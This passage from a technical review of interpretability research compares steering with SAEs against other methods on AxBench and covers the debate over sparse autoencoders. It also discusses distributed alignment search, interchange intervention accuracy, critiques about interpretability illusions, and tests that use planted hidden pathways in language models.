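This is a small change to the formula but a large one in purpose, since there is no algorithm to test any more.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark for comparing such edits with other ways of controlling a model. The detection part tests whether a method can recognize a given concept in a text. The steering part tests whether it can make the model work the concept into its answer to an unrelated instruction. Another language model gives each steered answer three marks from 0 to 2, for fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The final score is their harmonic mean, so a zero on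 any of them makes the score zero.

They tested 500 concepts on two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for these models, so the test should have favored the SAEs. LoRA is a common form of finetuning that trains small additions to the weights, and ReFT-r1 is a version of ReFT that uses one direction for both tasks. These are the averages.

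| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was the best way to steer the model. SAEs did badly at both detecting concepts and steering, and subtracting one average from another worked better. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but nearly useless for steering, so a direction that can be used to detect a concept won't necessarily work for steering.

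When Wu and colleagues chose SAE features by how well they detected the concept in labelled examples, instead of trusting the published labels, the detection score rose to 0.917 but the steering score stayed at 0.157.

### The reply

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that this was unfair to SAEs, and they make two main changes. First, they relabel the features. They take posts from eleven Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions, and measure how well each feature's activity predicts each tag. They drop rare tags, as well as features that seem to have little influence on the output, and keep the 50 best feature-tag pairs. Second, they choose the steering strength separately for each pair, from 20 candidates. They say AxBench used one strength for all features.

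With these changes, SAE steering on the larger Gemma model came close, on several of the forums, to LoRA's AxBench score of about 0.6. One typical success used the feature for alcohol. Asked how to say "good evening" in French, the steered model correctly answered "Bonsoir" and then advised drinking responsibly, which earned 1.5 out of 2.

The reply contradicts less of AxBench than its title suggests. Prompting still did best, and when Jørgensen and Hansen tested 100 random features with their published labels, they got the same poor results as Wu and colleagues. They also took the LoRA score from the earlier paper, which had used different concepts, instead of running LoRA again. Their own concepts seem to be easier, because the score for prompting went up as well, so LoRA might also have improved.

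The two papers also address different questions. AxBench starts from a desired concept and looks for a way to produce it, whereas Jørgensen and Hansen start from the features and keep those with the clearest labels. Their result shows that some SAE features steer well, but a user who wants a particular concept may not find a feature for it. Their method also failed on Llama 3.1 8B.

When they removed the step that checks a feature's causal influence on the output, steering got only slightly worse. Features that tracked a topic usually also made the model produce it, which wasn't guaranteed. The number of features the SAE allowed to be active at once also made little difference. This conflicts with *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, in which Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 SAEs to study the link between interpretability and steering.

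### Potts on both camps

Arora asked on Twitter whether anyone had had a diss track written about their paper. Potts answered on 9 June 2026 with a song with one verse against SAEs and one against causal methods. He later published long annotations to the song as *Methodological disaster zone*.

Potts mainly objects to SAEs because sparsity works against accuracy. The fewer features an SAE may use, the more readable they look and the less faithfully they reproduce the activation. Even a perfect reproduction wouldn't show which features are the true ones, since different sets can reproduce the activation equally well. Potts also doubts that SAEs discover concepts freely, because researchers keep adjusting the SAEs until the expected concepts appear. SAEs are also expensive. Potts estimates that the training compute for Gemma Scope alone would cost $210,000 to $350,000, and argues that thousands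 of small supervised models would be cheaper.

The reply to AxBench partly supports this. It improved the SAEs' performance by using labelled data, which reduced the independence from labels that had been their selling point.

Potts's sharpest criticism is of the field. He thinks that from May 2024 to March 2025, people treated interpretability and SAEs as the same thing, with little evidence that SAEs worked better than the alternatives. People gave bad results little weight until insiders began to report them. Potts isn't a neutral judge, since he co-wrote AxBench and DAS, but he was already complaining in August 2024 that the consensus on SAEs was premature.

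The second verse criticizes the causal methods that Potts himself favors. These methods often search every part of a model, and the more places they search, the more likely they are to find something by accident. They can find structure even in random networks, as the Alpaca study did. They also need carefully matched pairs of inputs, and Potts admits that choosing these may "stack the deck" for the hypothesis. Matching "2 * (3 + 5)" with "3 * (2 + 1)" is easy, but it is much less clear what to do with "(1 + 2) * (3 + 5)". To guard against accidental findings, Potts suggests testing them on new cases, though he grants that this can't help when the training data already include every relevant case.

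### Back to neurons

Potts suggests in one annotation that SAEs may be less necessary than they were. Newer language models have gates in their feed-forward layers, which process each word separately, and these gates resemble those in some SAEs. Potts suspects that such layers already do some of what an SAE does.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested the neurons directly in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. The work comes from the research organisation Transluce, and they thank Potts, who isn't an author. They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. The behaviour was again subject-verb agreement. To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average value and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. They also did the reverse, replacing only the neurons in the circuit, which should destroy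 the preference.

Earlier studies had measured the output of each feed-forward layer, after the layer had mixed its neurons together. Arora and colleagues measured the neurons before this mixing, which made the circuits about a hundred times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs. About 200 neurons then reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly.

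This seems to conflict with the premise of DAS, that variables lie along directions that cut across neurons, but both can be true. Inside a feed-forward layer, the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, which favours keeping information on single neurons. The running total that passes between layers, where researchers often apply DAS, has no such step to favour single coordinates.

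Arora and colleagues also asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 whose automatically written descriptions made sense. These fell into six groups, for ideas such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name another state's capital, but changing the "state" group didn't alter the top answer. Across 50 such questions, turning a single neuron up or down was usually enough to make the model name the state instead of its capital.

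The six groups are tidy partly because of how their neurons were selected, and the other 234 neurons are harder to describe. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. A list of neurons also leaves out how they combine, which a causal model is meant to describe. Others have since found smaller sets. Llama 3.1 8B uses just 28 neurons in one layer for base-10 addition, which it also uses in problems about months, according to work cited in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026).

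## How far has the method spread, and what do its critics say?

Swapping activations between inputs is now routine in interpretability. Potts credits Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues with doing it first, in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020), and says Geiger reached the idea independently, starting from Beckers and Halpern's work on abstraction. Vig's and Geiger's papers both went online in April 2020, and the published version of Geiger's cites Vig's.

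Vig and colleagues wanted to know which parts of GPT-2 carry gender bias. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. They kept "nurse" in the input but set a single neuron to the value it takes for "man", so that any change in the ratio had to come through that neuron. A small part of the network accounted for much of the effect. Replacing a neuron's value in this way is the same operation as an interchange intervention, but Vig and colleagues used it to measure how much of an effect each component carries, whereas Geiger used it to check whether the output matched an algorithm's prediction.

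The popular names also come from other groups. Kevin Meng and colleagues called their version "causal tracing" in 2022, and Potts thinks that Kevin Wang and colleagues coined "activation patching" in their study of GPT-2.

### What the group can claim

Potts's students can't claim credit for activation swapping in general. They have a much stronger claim to interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), which measures how often the swaps have the effect that a stated algorithm predicts, and distributed alignment search (DAS) is clearly their work.

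These two have spread less widely than plain swapping. In the lecture slides, Geiger lists papers that use causal mediation (Vig's framework) separately from those that use causal abstraction. The causal abstraction list has seventeen papers, and at least twelve have Potts or one of the five students as an author. One of the others is a critique. Geiger knows the work of collaborators best, so the list may miss outside users, but it doesn't suggest that the rest of the field has taken up the full framework.

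Stanford's 2026 course covers interchange interventions and DAS, but members of Potts's group teach it. Wu is the first author of pyvene, a library that makes both methods easy to run, and Geiger, Arora, Huang and Potts are among the co-authors. Researchers outside the group often use the same methods with other software, such as NNsight or TransformerLens.

The most ambitious joint effort is *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark with fixed tasks, fixed pairs of inputs and public leaderboards. Geiger was joint first author and Huang a co-author on the team of 23. One half of the benchmark compares methods for finding the components that matter for a task. This half requires no stated algorithm, and other groups' fast approximations to activation patching performed best. The other half tests methods for locating where a model stores a given variable of a stated algorithm,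 and scores most results with IIA.

For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm finds the position of the right answer and then looks up the letter there. Suppose the base labels its options A to D and the right answer is D, while the source uses other letters and its second option is right. Replacing the base's position with the source's should make the model answer B, but replacing the letter should make it answer with the source's letter. For two-digit addition, the variable is the carry from the ones column to the tens column. With 17 + 25 as the base and 30 + 47 as the source, the carry changes from 1 to 0, and the algorithm gives 32 instead of 42.

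The table gives some of the average scores across layers, in per cent.

| What the researchers swap | Answer position, Gemma 2 2B | City's continent, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried one, Llama 3.1 8B | Carried one, Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from DAS | 77 | 75 | 54 | 31 |
| Selected neurons | 63 | 68 | 47 | 33 |
| Selected SAE features | 51 | 64 | 38 | 32 |
| The whole activation | 44 | 53 | 35 | 29 |

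DAS had the best average for every variable except the carry variable in Gemma, where all the methods performed at chance. Mueller and colleagues don't find DAS's lead surprising, since only DAS learns its directions from the algorithm's answers. In the best single layer, selected neurons sometimes did as well as DAS or better. SAE features did no better than neurons, which agrees with AxBench. The models may have no carry variable, or they may store it in a way that no straight direction can capture.

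### Use by other teams

Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) used DAS on a question from linguistics in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*. Two of the three work at the University of Texas at Austin. In "I know who the man liked", the object of "liked" has moved to the front and left a gap, so the sentence can end there, whereas "I know that the man liked" still needs a word such as "him". Many linguists think that questions, relative clauses and sentences such as "It was the boy that the man liked" share this structure.

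Boguraev and colleagues tested whether language models handle different filler-gap constructions in a shared way. They trained DAS on some of seven constructions and tested the learned direction on others. In Pythia models, a direction learned from one construction often made the model predict a gap in another. It had much less effect on two control tasks, including subject-verb agreement. The transfer was stronger when both sentences were about people or both were about things, and it did not seem to extend across clause boundaries.

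They scored the results by the change in the odds, as in CausalGym, rather than by IIA. They chose DAS partly because it had done best in CausalGym, although much of that lead came from its ability to force answers. The transfer to new constructions largely addresses this concern, because a direction that merely forced one answer would be unlikely to work elsewhere.

The belief study that Geiger worked on with Northeastern University made the opposite choice and used IIA without DAS. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, and asked what one of them believes a container holds. They proposed that the model first finds the position of the right drink in the story and then uses that position to look up the drink.

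In one test, the base story mentions beer first and coffee second, and the right answer is coffee. The source story has different drinks, and the right answer is the first one, tea. Swapping in the source story's activation at the last word of the prompt after layer 56 changed the answer to tea. Between layers 34 and 52, the same swap changed it to beer. Beer is wrong for both stories, but it is what the algorithm predicts if the activation holds only "the first drink". The evidence is strong for stories of this kind, though each experiment used only 80 examples, all of which the model had answered correctly. Prakash and colleagues narrowed down where the model stores such variables by selecting from a fixed set of directions instead of learning new ones with DAS.

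The interpretability teams at the largest companies have other priorities. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued that attempts to reverse-engineer whole models had contributed too little to near-term goals, and called for more "pragmatic" work. Anthropic switched in March 2025 from SAEs to related networks that imitate a component's computation. Its researchers do run causal tests, typically suppressing or amplifying features to see whether the output changes as expected. These tests are closer to steering than to IIA, since they don't test a complete algorithm on many pairs of inputs. Some of the edits are also extreme. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that multiplied a feature's value by as much as 15.

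### The dispute over illusions

Nanda had earlier co-written the best-known criticism of DAS. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can produce the predicted answer by activating a pathway that the network does not normally use.

Their toy network copies a number x. Its three hidden units have the values x, 0 and x, and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so the output normally depends only on the third. With 1 as the base and 5 as the source, the activations are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Replacing the base's component along the diagonal between the first two units, (1, 1, 0)/√2, with the source's changes the base activation to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

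The first unit provided the information from the source, and the second provided the influence on the output. Neither helps the network copy anything, but a researcher would wrongly conclude that this direction stores x.

Makelov and colleagues found directions of this kind in GPT-2's feed-forward layers and expect them to be common. But they don't reject DAS. In the running total that passes between layers, DAS found a direction that they consider genuine, and further experiments supported it. Geiger joined them as a co-author of the 2024 conference version.

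Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and to the test behind it. In that test, Makelov and colleagues remove the part of a direction that the next weights map to zero, then repeat the swap with what remains. If most of the effect disappears, they count the direction as an illusion. Wu and colleagues show that a genuine direction can fail this test, using the toy network's third unit, which the network actually uses to produce its output. Only (0, 0.4, 0.2) of that unit's direction remains after the removal, and the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5.

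This result depends on leaving out a step in Makelov's code, which stretches the remaining part back to length one. Wu and colleagues expect the stretching to make the failure worse, but here it changes the activation to (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output returns to 5. The illusory direction also gives 5 after stretching, so the test still can't distinguish the two directions in this network.

The results from GPT-2 support the reply more clearly. The task was to complete sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 gets 91.6% of these right. The suspect directions in the feed-forward layers had an IIA of at most 4.2%. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how far a swap narrows the gap between the two names' scores. One direction narrowed it by 46.7% but almost never changed the answer. By the group's own standard,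 DAS had found nothing in the feed-forward layers, whereas it reached about 70% in the running total between layers.

Makelov and colleagues ran a second experiment on facts such as the location of the Eiffel Tower, training each direction on one pair of facts and testing it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues reasonably object that a direction trained this way only has to return the source's answer.

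Low scores in one model don't settle the general question, though. Potts now says that the structure in these examples is mathematically real but may not matter if no input could ever activate it. That concedes a lot to Makelov and colleagues, because most researchers who use DAS want to know how a model normally works.

### Can any algorithm fit any network?

DAS can only rotate an activation, which is a linear operation. The definition of causal abstraction also allows curved, non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without a limit on these maps, any algorithm can count as an abstraction of any network under five assumptions:

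- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- Different inputs always give different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer has some activation that leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons in the right order to match the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

If no layer loses any information, a flexible enough map can identify the input from the activation, compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, and insert an activation that produces that output. The map then performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

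Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. They used the equality task from the first DAS study, in which a network compares two pairs of objects. IIA fell sharply in the third layer with linear maps, as it had in the original study, but was close to perfect in every layer with non-linear ones. With non-linear maps, IIA reached over 80% even for a network with random weights.

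They then tested Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, which can't do the task. The 410-million-parameter model begins to learn the task at about training step 3,000, but the most flexible map fitted the model almost perfectly from the start. Linear maps followed the model's ability much more closely, although they sometimes scored higher than the model.

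One answer is that an explanation has to work on new cases. The proof only shows that a suitable map exists, and such a map may amount to extreme overfitting. When Sutter and colleagues tested the maps on names absent from training, IIA was low. The maps had passed tests with new sentences, so an ordinary split between training and test data isn't enough. Potts recommends tests on new cases but doubts that they alone can answer this objection.

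The problem is limited for ordinary DAS because it uses linear maps, but some variables may be stored non-linearly. Potts and Geiger co-wrote a 2024 study of small recurrent networks that store sequences this way, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that non-linear storage also explains the missing carried one. Researchers who allow non-linear maps to find such variables have no agreed way to decide how much flexibility is too much.

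### Activations that never occur naturally

Potts is also a co-author of Grant and colleagues' paper, which shows that interventions, including linear swaps, can push a model's activations outside the region they naturally occupy. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius r around the origin. Replacing the first coordinate of the base (0, r) with that of the source (r, 0) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that for almost any shape, some coordinate swap will produce a point outside the natural region. They also found such shifts in practice, with DAS on Alpaca, with SAEs, and with edits that add the difference between two averages.

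An edit that moves activations outside the region natural inputs produce can be harmless if later layers ignore the change. It can also activate a unit that stays inactive for every natural input, as in Makelov's example, or look fine in one context but change the answer in another. Which of these effects matters depends on the claim. A researcher who only wants to know whether a layer affects the output can tolerate more of them than one who wants to describe each step.

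Their remedy adds a penalty to DAS training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DAS}}+\epsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. For the second, Grant and colleagues average natural activations from inputs that already have the variable values the swap is meant to produce, and penalise the edited activation for its distance from that average. The number ε sets the weight of this penalty. On Alpaca's price task, a small ε brought the edited activations closer to natural ones without lowering IIA. In a small artificial network, a version of the penalty also helped the learned directions work on new classes. But the penalty reduces harmless and harmful shifts alike, and the researchers had no general way to tell them apart.

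In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways are inactive on every normal prompt in the test set, so the models behave as before, but a swap may activate them. Switching a pathway off then shows whether a successful swap depended on it.

DAS was very good at finding planted pathways. On a task about choosing "he" or "she", 81–100% of its successful swaps got most of their effect from these pathways, except where Liu and Chen had kept every affected neuron within its natural range. Distance from the nearest natural activation did not help identify these cases. On this task, the swaps that worked for the wrong reason tended to lie closer to natural activations than the other successful swaps did. This raises doubts about Grant and colleagues' remedy, which relies on reducing distance at the same point.

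Liu and Chen instead check neurons further downstream. They rerun the model after a swap, hold each later neuron within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measure how much of the swap's effect disappears. This test usually identified swaps that succeeded through the wrong mechanism when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. It was much less reliable when each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural.

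When Liu and Chen applied the check to unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful swaps in GPT-2 and the Pythia models depended on out-of-range neurons. So DAS will use a hidden pathway if there is one, but the obvious kind seems to be rare in these models. The results for Qwen2.5-7B were less reassuring. When Liu and Chen kept DAS from using the directions that seemed to carry the real signal, it still found others that changed the verb from singular to plural, and about 30% of those successful swaps relied on out-of-range activity.
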